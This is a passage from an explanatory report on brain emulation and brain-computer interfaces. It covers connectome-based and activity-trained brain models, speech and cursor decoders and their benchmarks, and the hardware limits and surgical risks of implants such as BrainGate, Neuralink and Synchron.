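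That is a better result than producing the right behaviour alone, because it concerns what individual cell types do between the visual input and the behaviour. It was possible because the fly's eye repeats nearly the same circuit across the whole visual field, and because that circuit's purpose is well understood. The repetition lets neurons of one type share their settings, so the model needed only 734 free parameters. Few other circuits are as repetitive, and for much of a mammal's cortex nobody could specify a task for the network to learn.

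Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar, theorists at Columbia University, studied what happens in less convenient circuits. They used two artificial networks, a "teacher" that stands for the real brain and a "student" that stands for the model. In simplified form, the activity $r_i$ of each neuron follows

$$r_i(t+1) = \phi\!\left(a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j(t) + b_i\right)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed response curve. The student has the same connection strengths $w_{ij}$ as the teacher, as if from a perfect connectome, but has to learn each neuron's sensitivity $a_i$ and background drive $b_i$.

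When the student was trained only to produce the teacher's output, its internal activity often differed considerably from the teacher's. The values of $a_i$ and $b_i$ could compensate for one another, so exact wiring and correct behaviour weren't enough to identify the mechanism. When the student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons usually matched too. The number of recordings needed depended more on how varied the network's activity was than on how many neurons it contained.

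This is encouraging for emulation, because recording every neuron in a large brain is impossible. But it is a best case, because the student started with exact connection strengths and its neurons obeyed the same equation as the teacher's. A real connectome contains tracing errors, and its synapse counts are only a rough guide to connection strength. The recorded neurons would also have to be active in all the relevant ways, because recordings from a resting animal leave the settings of fear or hunger circuits largely undetermined.

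The recordings needed to copy a particular person are harder to get, because they should come from that person before the brain is scanned, and implanted electrodes could sample only a tiny fraction of the neurons. Modellers would therefore have to assume that cells of the same type behave alike in different people. This assumption does much less harm in a generic brain model.

### Models that learn from recordings alone

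An activity-trained model doesn't use a connectome. Wang and colleagues trained the best-known example on the brain activity of mice watching films. It appeared in 2025 alongside the MICrONS map of the same brain area. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, compares it to a flight simulator on which scientists can try out experiments. The network's inputs are the film and the animal's running and pupil movements. Most of the network is shared between mice, and a small part is fitted to each individual, so modeling a new mouse takes far less data than modeling the first ones.

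The model's main achievement is generalising beyond films to moving dots and patterns of noise. Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function* adds that the model predicted the types and locations of neurons, which it had never been given. Researchers could check those predictions against the MICrONS images. A neuron's responses therefore contain some information about its anatomy, and a model of responses can capture part of that information.

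The network's internal parts still don't correspond to cells or synapses, so a researcher couldn't find a particular connection in the model and test what cutting it would do. The recordings cover part of one sensory system in awake mice with their heads held still, and the predictions depend on knowing what the mouse sees. No one could use a film to predict the activity produced by choosing a mate or remembering a maze.

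ZAPBench, a benchmark built on Google's zebrafish recording, tests a harder kind of prediction. A model receives a short stretch of activity and must forecast roughly the next half minute for every neuron. The benchmark leaves one type of visual stimulation out of the training data to test whether models can handle new stimuli. Small errors matter more here than in the mouse experiments because each moment's forecast is the starting point for the next.

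Google and its partners are also mapping the wiring of the same fish. Once they finish, researchers will be able to add the real connections to a forecasting model and see whether its forecasts improve. Better forecasts for stimuli missing from the training data would be good evidence that the wiring adds information recordings can't easily supply. If the forecasts don't improve, the map might be too inaccurate, or the model might be using it badly.

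Comparable models of the human brain simulate regions instead of cells. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people's brains, each divided into 90 regions. Researchers adjusted each model until its simulated fMRI signal resembled that person's resting scan. In a test on 2,018 of the participants, personalised models matched the scans 12 per cent better on average than models fitted to a group.

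Some of that improvement reflects real anatomy. The researchers compared the fitted settings with the volume of grey matter in each region, which they hadn't used in the fitting, and found an average correlation of 0.27. A correlation of that size accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation, so the settings are informative but far from a measurement of the tissue. Such a model might help researchers study dementia, but it can't store memories because each of its regions stands for nearly a billion neurons.

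A team led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick proposes in a review that brain models be judged by how much biological data constrains them, instead of by how many neurons they contain, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. The reviewers expect human models to combine microscopic maps of small regions, statistics about cell types and MRI scans of the individual. They argue that a true digital twin has to change as the person does, which requires repeated measurements that a scan of dead tissue can't provide.

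### What the largest simulations contain

By the review's standard, the largest simulations are less impressive than their size suggests. In 2025 the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that the simulation has nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Its neurons are modeled in much more detail than the fly model's.

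The team had no mouse connectome, so they built the network from databases of cell types and long-range connections between regions. Each neuron has a plausible number of synapses, about 2,600 on average, but the particular connections don't come from any one mouse. According to the article, the digital brain behaves like a real one. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the Allen Institute, describes it more carefully as a technical milestone that shows such models can run. Researchers could use the model to study how a seizure might spread, as long as they checked the results in animals.

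The Digital Twin Brain from Feng's team at Fudan has 86 billion neurons, but they are simple. Simulating one second of activity takes about two minutes. Feng's MRI scan doesn't determine the individual synapses, so the computer draws them at random within the limits set by the scan. Different random draws would produce different brains that fit the scan equally well. A faster computer would speed up the simulation but wouldn't help researchers choose among them.

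The fly model has a millionth as many neurons, but it is much closer to an emulation because its connections are those of an actual fly and experimenters have tested its predictions cell by cell.

### The missing update rules

None of the whole-brain models described above changes its synaptic strengths as it runs, although a few were trained beforehand.

In the equations of the fly model, a disturbance to a neuron's voltage fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds once input stops, so less than a ten-thousandth of it is left after a fifth of a second. Some circuits can hold information for longer by keeping themselves active, as the ring of neurons that acts as the fly's compass does, and Shiu and colleagues note that a similar model reproduced this. But the model keeps no trace of the information once that activity ends. After a smell was paired with an electric shock a hundred times,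 the model would respond to the smell exactly as it had before, whereas a live fly would learn to avoid it.

To learn, the model needs update rules, which specify how synapses and neurons change with experience. Many theoretical rules have roughly this form:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y\, m$$

The change in a synapse's strength, $\Delta w$, depends on the activity of the sending cell $x$, the activity of the receiving cell $y$ and the level of a neuromodulator $m$, such as dopamine. The constant $\eta$ sets how quickly the synapse changes. This rule varies a good deal among real synapses. In the fly's main centre for learning about smells, dopamine weakens the synapses of cells that are active when it arrives, whether or not the receiving cell fires, so $\Delta w$ doesn't depend on $y$ and $\eta$ is negative.

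A connectome shows the synaptic strengths that such rules have produced, but many histories and rules could have produced the same strengths. To measure a rule, experimenters have to observe the same synapse before and after a known experience, and repeat this for different cell types, neuromodulator levels and timescales. They have done this for a small number of synapses, mostly over minutes or hours. Changes over months are harder to measure because the experiment has to last as long as the change, and other experiences intervene.

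Fly models can work without these rules for longer than mammal models can. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that wiring accounts for much of what their circuits do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Successfully predicting a fly's reflexes is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for a mouse, and even weaker evidence that it would work for a person.

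A human emulation with fixed synapses might recall old memories and hold a thought while the underlying neural activity lasted, but it couldn't form lasting new memories, much like a patient with severe amnesia. It could be more impaired than such a patient, because it would also lack the brief, second-to-second changes in synapses that people may need to follow a conversation.

Adding approximate rules is also risky because their errors accumulate. If a rule strengthened a group of synapses by an extra 1 per cent each day and nothing corrected it, after a year they would be about 38 times as strong as they should be. Brains have mechanisms that keep activity within bounds, and a model would need these mechanisms too, with the right speeds and limits.

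Modellers could try to infer the rules by training a network until it learned at the same pace as a real animal. They would face the same difficulty that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found, but with more unknowns. Several sets of rules could produce the same learning in the experiments used for training and then diverge over the following months, so modellers would have to compare the model with animals that had lived through those months.

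## How much do brain-computer interfaces depend on deep learning?

Most of the best decoders for brain-computer interfaces now use deep learning. Many use a neural network trained on recordings from the implant's user. Speech implants usually add a large pretrained model, such as a language model that corrects the decoded words. The leading speech decoders do not depend on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, although a device could.

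### Devices that need no neural network

The cochlear implant, which gives deaf people some hearing, relies on signal processing that is older than deep learning. A processor behind the ear splits sound into frequency bands and measures the loudness of each. It then sends pulses of matching strength to a row of electrodes in the inner ear, where position corresponds to pitch. The user's brain learns to recognise words from these pulses, so the software doesn't have to.

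Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and some tremors, needs even less computation. An implanted generator sends regular pulses through electrodes deep in the brain, and a clinician adjusts their strength. Some newer devices also record a brain rhythm and change the current when the rhythm crosses a threshold, which takes only a simple comparison. Speech implants, by contrast, read from the brain but don't stimulate it, as *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes.

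Reading from the brain requires a decoder, but for a cursor it can be simple. For years researchers used the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that engineers also use in navigation. It assumes that two equations hold:

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + w_t$$

$$y_t = C x_t + q_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's intended cursor velocity at time $t$, and $y_t$ is the list of firing rates at the electrodes. The equation for $x_t$ is based on the assumption that people change direction gradually, so the intended velocity is close to what it was a moment earlier, apart from a random change $w_t$. The equation for $y_t$ is based on the assumption that each neuron's firing rate depends linearly on the intended velocity, plus noise $q_t$.

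Many times a second, the filter predicts the next velocity from its last estimate and calculates the firing rates that this velocity should produce. It compares these rates with the recorded ones and adjusts its prediction part of the way towards the velocity that matches the recording. For example, if the filter predicts 10 centimetres a second to the right, the recorded rates correspond to 6, and the recording has a weight of a quarter, the new estimate is 9. The filter gives noisier neurons a smaller weight.

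With 256 electrodes and a cursor that moves in two dimensions, $C$ contains only 512 numbers. Ordinary regression can estimate them, along with the amount of noise, from a few minutes of practice data. The decoder can also work despite being inaccurate, because the user sees the cursor and corrects for errors.

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, replaced a simple linear decoder, a close relative of the Kalman filter, with a small recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. Their participant, T15, is paralysed by ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys motor neurons), and few people can understand his speech. After the switch, the average time he needed to gain control of the cursor each day fell from 2 minutes to 0.8, and his total daily calibration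 time fell from 16.9 minutes to 9.2. He selected targets at least as well as before.

The comparison somewhat favours the network, because it had learned from up to 44 earlier sessions, while the linear decoder started afresh each day. The network is very small, with about 87,000 parameters based on its published dimensions. The team used a linear decoder for mouse clicks throughout. Deep learning made the cursor more convenient, but T15 could already control his computer without it.

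### How a speech decoder works

Speech is harder to decode than cursor movement. The decoder has to distinguish dozens of sounds, and the user can't steer a word while it is coming out. T15's system does it in four steps:

1. For each of 256 electrodes, software counts spikes and measures the strength of the signal in the frequency range where spikes occur. It does this in bins of 20 milliseconds, so each bin contains 512 numbers.
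2. A neural network reads the bins. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs a probability for each of 39 phonemes (the speech sounds of English), for silence, and for a "blank" that means no new sound.
3. A search program assembles the phonemes into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. It keeps the most promising partial sentences and discards the rest, with help from an n-gram model, a table of how likely each word is after the few words before it.
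4. When the user finishes, a large language model rescores the best complete sentences.

The network in step 2 was originally recurrent, and the team later replaced it with a transformer. When training either network, they knew which sentence T15 was trying to say but not when he attempted each sound. They therefore used connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of every possible timing that puts the phonemes in the right order.

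The search and the rescoring both look for the sentence that maximises

$$\log P(\text{signals} \mid \text{words}) + \alpha \log P(\text{words})$$

The left-hand term measures how well the sentence explains the recording. In practice, the network's phoneme probabilities replace it. The right-hand term measures how likely someone is to say the sentence at all, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. When $\alpha = 1$, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine evidence with prior expectations.

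Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and two candidates remain, with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Neural score | Language score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My back hurts" | −12.0 | −8 | −12.0 + 0.5 × (−8) = −16.0 |
| "My pack hurts" | −11.5 | −14 | −11.5 + 0.5 × (−14) = −18.5 |

The brain signals slightly favour "pack", by a factor of about 1.6. The language model assigns "back" about 400 times the probability of "pack", so "back" wins for any $\alpha$ above about 0.08. That is usually correct, but a hiker with a badly fitting rucksack might have meant "pack", in which case the language model would have replaced the right word with the wrong one.

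The recurrent network is much smaller than the language model. T15's recurrent network has roughly 30 million parameters, not counting the layers that adjust it to each day's signals. OPT, a language model that several teams have used for rescoring, has 6.7 billion. The language model also causes most of the delay. With the transformer, the system typically took 1.8 seconds to finalise a sentence, including 1.6 seconds for language modelling.

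### From imagined handwriting to speech at home

In 2021 Francis Willett's team at Stanford University asked a man with paralysed limbs to imagine writing letters by hand. They recorded over 30,000 characters from two electrode arrays in the hand area of his motor cortex, according to *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness*, and trained a recurrent network to recognise them.

Two teams then published large-vocabulary speech decoders in the same issue of *Nature* in 2023. Willett's team described theirs in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*. Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues (2023) described the other in *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*. Their decoder used electrodes on the surface of the brain, and it also produced a synthetic voice and moved an avatar's face. Each row of this table describes one participant, and the last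 three all describe T15.

| Study | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, 2021 | 192 in the cortex | Any spelling | 18 | About 6% of characters |
| Speech, Willett's team, 2023 | 128 in the cortex | 50 | 62 | 9.1% |
| Same participant | 128 in the cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Speech, Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 253 on the cortex | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
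| Speech, Card's team, 2024 | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | About 32 | 2.5% |
| T15 in 2026, trying to speak aloud | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| T15 in 2026, mouthing silently | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

The participants, the number of electrodes and their positions all changed, so the fall in word errors from about 24 to under 1 per cent doesn't measure progress in software. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports that T15's decoder already got only 0.44 per cent of words wrong in his first session, after 30 minutes of practice sentences, with a vocabulary of 50 words.

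In 2025 researchers turned to producing a voice directly. Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues, in *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, note that delays of more than a few seconds disrupt a conversation. Their system synthesises speech while the person is still trying to talk. Another system, built for T15, processes each 10 milliseconds of signal in less than 10 milliseconds and lets him control his tone, but no language model corrects its output. According to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), listeners who chose among six sentences matched its speech to the right one 94 per cent of the time, while those who wrote down what they heard got a median of 44 per cent of words wrong.

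The best evidence of everyday use comes from T15, who used his implant at home for over 3,800 hours in almost two years. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. By his own rating, the system got 53 per cent of them exactly right, and he corrected another 13 per cent. It got 26 per cent mostly right and 8 per cent wrong. Card and colleagues acknowledge that the system is less accurate in free conversation than when he reads sentences off a screen. Long utterances account for part of the difference, since one wrong word keeps a sentence from being exactly right.

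People who can't use speech have also benefited. *Brain implant lets paralyzed patients type with their thoughts at near-able-bodied speeds* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an implant that decodes attempted finger movements on a virtual keyboard. One of its two users reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, and calibration took as few as 30 sentences. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* explains that a recurrent network distinguishes 30 finger movements. A five-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, then corrects the text.

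### Better decoders for the same recordings

T15's team switched from the recurrent network to a transformer on day 600 after surgery, but didn't formally measure how much the change helped. The Brain-to-Text benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison of decoders. All entrants receive the same recordings and transcribe test sentences whose correct text the organisers keep secret, so differences in accuracy come from the decoder and its language model.

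The 2024 benchmark uses data from the participant in Willett's speech study and has 8,800 training sentences and 1,200 test sentences. The 2025 benchmark uses data from participant T15 and has 8,072 training sentences and 1,450 test sentences. *LightBeam* (2026) notes that all the 2024 sentences come from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, whereas the 2025 sentences are more varied and include random sequences of words.

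In *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24*, Willett, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed the first competition. Their baseline, a recurrent network with a five-gram model and OPT, got 9.7 per cent of words wrong, and the winner got 5.8 per cent wrong. The winning team noticed that how the mouth moves to form a "d" depends on the preceding vowel, so they trained their network on about 1,600 transitions between sounds instead of 40 separate sounds. This reduced the error rate to about 8.1 per cent. They then trained ten such networks and used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, to merge the ten transcripts. Errors fell to 7.3 per cent when they only showed GPT-3.5 some examples of the task, and to 5.8 per cent when they fine-tuned it. Merging contributed about 60 per cent of the total improvement over the baseline.

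Newer network designs did not help at that stage. One team tried Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, and did worse than the baseline, then improved the recurrent network to 8.0 per cent by adjusting its training and adding a few standard layers. Willett and colleagues suggest that signals about a phoneme occur close to the moment of attempting it, so a network gains little from using much earlier signals. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) later beat the baseline with a transformer, hiding stretches of the recording during training so that the network couldn't memorise them.

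Later systems try to convert signals to text without a separate search. The table shows some of them with and without an external language model.

| System | External language model | 2024 benchmark | 2025 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Five-gram and OPT | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| BIT (2025) | None | 15.7% | 11.1% |
| BIT (2025) | Five-gram and OPT | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| BEST (2026) | None | 12.6% | 5.2% |
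| BEST (2026) | Five-gram | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| MAS-BIT (2026) | None | 6.9% | 3.6% |

These results all come from single systems. Merging many networks lowers error rates further on the 2024 recordings. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) reports that BIT's best entries merge 10 networks for the 2024 benchmark and 29 for the 2025 one. Wizwand's automatically compiled tables, *Speech Decoding on Brain-to-Text 2024 (hold-out)* and *Brain-to-Text on Brain-to-Text 2025 (hold-out set)*, list BIT's lowest error rates as 5.1 and 1.8 per cent, respectively.

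BIT, BEST and MAS-BIT are marked "None" in the table, but each contains a pretrained model that generates the text, so they still have knowledge of language. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) tested a decoder with no language model at all, which got 23.8 per cent of characters wrong on the validation sentences.

*MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that uses one pretrained speech-recognition model in three roles. The model drafts one sentence from a neural network's internal signals and another from the network's phoneme probabilities. It then acts as an arbiter, comparing both drafts with the brain signals and writing the final sentence. In 80 validation sentences where both drafts contained errors, the arbiter got every word right.

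The arbiter's corrections in MAS-BIT depended on the brain recording, though after the failures of EEG-to-text it was reasonable to suspect that the language model was guessing. 64 of the 80 sentences couldn't have been assembled from the words of the two drafts, and when the researchers removed the arbiter's direct access to the brain signals, it could no longer produce any of those 64. MAS-BIT has so far worked only offline, and it can't start until a sentence ends.

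Benchmark scores may still exaggerate what a user would notice. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) cautions that some comparisons also change the language model and adapt it to text like the benchmark's. Adapting the model to telephone conversations lowers the error rate on Switchboard, but may not help a user tell a nurse what is wrong with a feeding tube.

### What contributes most to accuracy?

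Willett's team tested the effect of vocabulary size in the same participant. The system got 9.1 per cent of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8 per cent wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The network got about a fifth of phonemes wrong in both cases, but a smaller vocabulary leaves fewer plausible mistakes.

The team then reran the recordings with a better language model. Word errors fell from 23.8 to 17.4 per cent, although the phonemes were the same. Testing on sentences recorded closer in time to the training data reduced errors further, to 11.8 per cent. In another offline test, the team left out some of the electrodes and found that each doubling of the number of electrodes used cut word errors by nearly half.

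By that measure, all the work on decoders for the 2024 benchmark has helped about as much as doubling the electrodes would, cutting errors from 9.7 to between 5 and 6 per cent. On the 2025 recordings, the improvement is equivalent to two or more doublings. This comparison is rough because the trend might not continue beyond the team's 128 electrodes. Studies that compare different people are weaker evidence. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* describes two stroke patients whose decoders were 87.7 and 98.5 per cent accurate, and attributes the difference to the second patient's denser electrodes, but the patients also differed in other ways.

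Much of the benefit of language modelling comes from the n-gram model, which is essentially a table of word counts and much older than deep learning. Adding a five-gram model halved BEST's errors on the 2024 benchmark and cut them by more than two thirds on the 2025 one. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) compared ways of turning one participant's recordings into speech. Decoding the recordings into text first, with a five-gram model, gave a word error rate of 22.9 per cent, and having a large language model rerank the candidates reduced it only to 20.6. Producing speech without the text step gave 47.2 per cent.

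Larger pretrained models don't necessarily do better. In *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a range of text-generating models in BEST on T15's recordings. This table shows each model's best validation result before any external language model was applied.

| Pretrained model | Parameters | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny (speech) | 34 million | 28.5% |
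| Whisper-small (speech) | 244 million | 6.8% |
| Whisper-medium (speech) | 769 million | 13.1% |
| Aero1-Audio (speech) | 1.5 billion | 8.3% |
| Whisper-large (speech) | 1.55 billion | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (text) | 8 billion | 10.5% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that large models overfit, meaning that they learn the noise in a small set of recordings. That is plausible with about 8,000 training sentences, but they built BEST around Whisper-small, so the rest of the system may suit that model best. Their efficiency figures are also hard to accept as they stand, because they give BEST's total size as 59 million parameters, although its Whisper model alone has 244 million. Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support for the claim about large models, since a single-model version of their decoder did worse with a 4-billion-parameter model than with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. But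 the two models came from different developers, so size may not be the reason.

More data could change this. In 2024 Willett and colleagues expected that researchers could soon collect 100,000 sentences from one person. T15 has since confirmed or corrected about 121,000 sentences at home, and his team trains his decoder on the ones it got right. The team can't release the recordings because they contain his private conversations, so nobody else can use them to test whether larger models would help.

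### Learning from other people's brains

Every implant sits in a slightly different place and picks up different neurons, so for a long time each user's decoder had to learn from that user alone. Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding* that combining patients' data could make implants easier to use, because individual training takes so much recording. A common method gives each person a small input layer that converts their electrode signals into a shared format, and uses the same network for everybody after that.

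The largest reduction so far in the training data needed from each person comes from a transformer trained on data from six people with ALS or stroke. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) reports that training on all six together halved the word error rate, on average, compared with training on each person alone. When the researchers adapted the decoder to a new person using fewer than 200 of that person's sentences, its word error rate was under 7 per cent.

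T15's first decoder had 473 training sentences by its second day and still got about 10 per cent of words wrong with the large vocabulary. At the pace of his early sessions, 200 sentences would take between half an hour and 65 minutes. So a shared decoder may have more than halved the initial training, though the comparison is between different people with different implants. Testing both kinds of decoder on the same new users would show how much time the shared one saves.

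Other results are more modest. Training MAS-BIT on two participants together reduced its errors by 12 to 16 per cent compared with training on each separately. *BrainWhisperer* (2026), which adapts a pretrained speech recogniser to brain signals, reduced its error rate from 10.2 to 8.7 per cent by adding recordings from other datasets. Pretraining BIT on recordings from monkeys and people lowered its errors on the 2024 benchmark from 16.5 to 15.7 per cent without an external language model, and nearly all of that gain came from the human data.

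The six-person decoder probably gained more because it had more human speech to learn from. Attempted speech involves similar movements in everyone, which makes it a good candidate for a decoder shared between people. This doesn't suggest that decoders for memories or opinions would also transfer.

### What would stall without further progress?

If deep learning stopped improving now, cochlear implants and deep brain stimulation would be almost unaffected. Cursor and click control would keep improving as engineers made better electrodes and calibration tasks. Typing with attempted finger movements already works well with a recurrent network and an n-gram model. Existing speech decoders would keep working, and T15's would still be retrained on the sentences he confirmed each day.

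Progress would slow most in fast, silent speech and in direct voice synthesis. When T15 mouths words instead of trying to say them aloud, he speaks faster and tires less, but the error rate rises to 3.5 per cent. Direct voice synthesis has to produce sound before a language model can check the whole sentence, so the network must become much more accurate or learn to use context as it goes. Quick set-up for new users would also suffer, since it depends on networks that can combine recordings from many people.

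None of these decoders requires frontier AI. T15's transformer took 24 to 36 hours to train on one consumer graphics card, and the pretrained models inside the best benchmark systems have at most a few billion parameters. GPT-3.5 is the most general system any of these decoders used, and it only chose between transcripts and combined them. Zhang and colleagues did use frontier models (ChatGPT, Codex and Claude) to help write their software and edit their paper, so better AI could speed up decoder development even if the decoders don't use it.

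Interfaces that decode inner speech, in which a person imagines words without trying to move, would benefit from better decoders but also need better signals. The Scientist's *Brain-Computer Interface Lets Users Communicate Using Thoughts* describes a 2025 study of four people with implants in the motor cortex. The decoder identified words in imagined sentences with 74 per cent accuracy, from a vocabulary of 125,000. Imagined speech activated the same regions as attempted speech, but more weakly. A language model can turn a weak signal into a plausible sentence, but if the electrodes haven't recorded enough to distinguish "back" from "pack", the model can only output the more common word.

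## What limits brain-computer interfaces apart from software?

A decoder can only use the signals that the implant records. The implant has to record from enough neurons and last for years in tissue that reacts against it, without overheating that tissue or running out of power.

### How many neurons an electrode picks up

The voltage from a spike fades quickly with distance, so an electrode inside the cortex can usually pick up individual neurons only within about a tenth of a millimetre. The volume of tissue within that distance is

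$$\frac{4}{3}\pi \times (0.1\ \text{mm})^3 \approx 0.004\ \text{mm}^3$$

The cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped contains about 16,000 neurons, so an electrode there would have about 70 within range. In practice, an electrode rarely picks up more than a handful of distinct neurons. Many neurons rarely fire, and the spikes of the more distant ones are too similar to tell apart or too weak to distinguish from noise.

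Many research participants have received Utah arrays, silicon chips with about a hundred stiff needles. According to *Neural Interfaces for Intracortical Recording*, the needles are 250 to 400 micrometres apart. So even at the depth of the tips, the electrodes reach only a fifth to a half of the tissue, and they miss most of the tissue above and below. Packing the needles more tightly would record from more neurons but would also displace and injure more tissue. Electrodes on the brain's surface or in a blood vessel do less damage, but they are further from the neurons and record mainly the combined activity of groups of neurons.

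### How long the signal lasts

The brain responds to a needle electrode as it does to other wounds. Small bleeds are common near the tips, and supporting cells called glia form a layer between the electrode and the neurons. The implant's materials also deteriorate. *Mechanical and Biological Interactions of Implants with the Brain* lists broken electrodes, corroded contacts and failing insulation alongside inflammation. It also reports that two early participants in human trials lost the signal, one after 6.5 months because of a short circuit and the other after 10 months because of an unexplained fault.

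Researchers long disagreed about whether such arrays could last. *Slow Firing Single Units Are Essential for Optimal Decoding of Silent Speech* cites a finding that 85 per cent of single neurons are lost after three years, and argues that an implant for restoring speech should work for at least 50 years. The largest study so far, *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It followed 14 people in the BrainGate trials, a long-running American research programme, for up to 7.3 years.

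Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) reports that the 20 BrainGate arrays picked up single neurons on an average of 35.6 per cent of their electrodes, a share that fell by only 7 percentage points over the recording period. Of 14 arrays tested for decoding movement, 11 remained useful throughout. But three of the 20 lost much of their signal within a year, so the average is a poor guide to what an individual patient can expect. The BrainGate team also evaluated its own trials, without a comparison group, and left out people who joined between 2021 and 2025.

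The two results may be compatible. An electrode that loses one neuron can pick up another, so the number of working electrodes may hold steady while the set of recorded neurons changes. Retraining the decoder can compensate for this, but scientists still can't follow the same cells for years, for instance to learn how they change with experience.

It is also hard to find out why arrays fail in people. *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces* (Woeppel, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) examined arrays that surgeons had removed and noted that nobody had previously studied material damage and tissue reactions in human implants.

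### Retracted threads and a faulty cable

The brain shifts slightly inside the skull, and a stiff needle doesn't move with it. Neuralink therefore uses flexible threads, but these can slip out. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the neck, became the first person to receive the company's implant. Within weeks some of the threads had pulled out of his brain, leaving fewer working electrodes, and his control of a computer cursor deteriorated. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* reports that the company then changed the recording algorithm and said he went on to exceed his original performance.

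Software thus made up for the whole loss when the task was moving a cursor. This was possible because many neurons carry overlapping information about an intended movement, and a cursor needs only a direction and a speed. Losing electrodes would harm speech decoding more. On the trend that Willett's team found, losing half of them would nearly double the word errors, and no algorithm could recover the activity of the disconnected neurons.

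Neuralink says it has since fixed the problem. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own publications, reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants.

Synchron, a company based in New York, has had a hardware failure that software couldn't repair. Its Stentrode is a mesh tube that doctors thread through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. In November 2026 Wired reported that the company had paused trials of the second version. Synchron said the fault was in the cable carrying signals from the implant to its electronics, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). The company also said that it had found no safety problem and that the US Food and Drug Administration had not ordered the pause. Some volunteers already had the device implanted.

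### Heat, power and wireless data

An international standard allows the surface of an electronic implant to be at most 2°C warmer than the body, which limits how much power the implant can use. Batteries also pose risks. According to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Musk's brain implant company given human study approval*, employees told Reuters that the FDA rejected Neuralink's first application for a human trial in 2022 and that the lithium battery was among the major issues.

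Some designs move part of the electronics away from the brain. News India Times' *She lost her voice* explains that Paradromics, a company in Texas, runs a wire under the skin from its implant to a wireless transceiver in the chest. This extends the surgical site and adds another cable that could fail.

Wireless transmission is a tighter limit than it might seem. If an implant samples 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second, at 10 bits a sample, it produces

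$$1024 \times 20{,}000 \times 10 \approx 205\ \text{million bits per second}$$

In a public compression challenge in 2024, Neuralink gave about this figure for its N1 implant and said the device could transmit only about 1 million bits a second. The implant must therefore discard or compress nearly everything it records. Sending a 4-bit count of the spikes at each electrode 50 times a second would take only 0.2 million bits a second. Such counts are enough for many decoders, including those for speech, which work from similar 20-millisecond bins. But the counts omit the exact timing of the spikes and combine spikes from neurons that share an electrode, which matters for working out the circuit.

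### The risks of surgery

The best long-term safety record comes from the same BrainGate programme. *Interim safety profile from the feasibility study* (2023) covers 14 people with one or two arrays each. Infobae reports 68 device-related adverse events, most of them skin irritation around the connector on the head, and six serious events linked to the device or the operation. None permanently increased a participant's disability or required doctors to remove an implant. Wireless implants avoid the connector but need power inside the body.

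Fourteen people are too few to rule out a rare disaster. If a complication affects a proportion $p$ of patients, the chance that $n$ patients all escape it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With 14 patients, this chance falls to 5 per cent only when $p$ reaches about 19 per cent. A record of no permanent injuries is therefore statistically compatible with a risk of nearly one in five, though experience with other brain surgery suggests that the true risk is far lower. Neuralink said in January 2026 that none of its 21 participants had had a serious device-related adverse event. If that is accurate, the upper limit on the risk falls to 13 per cent.

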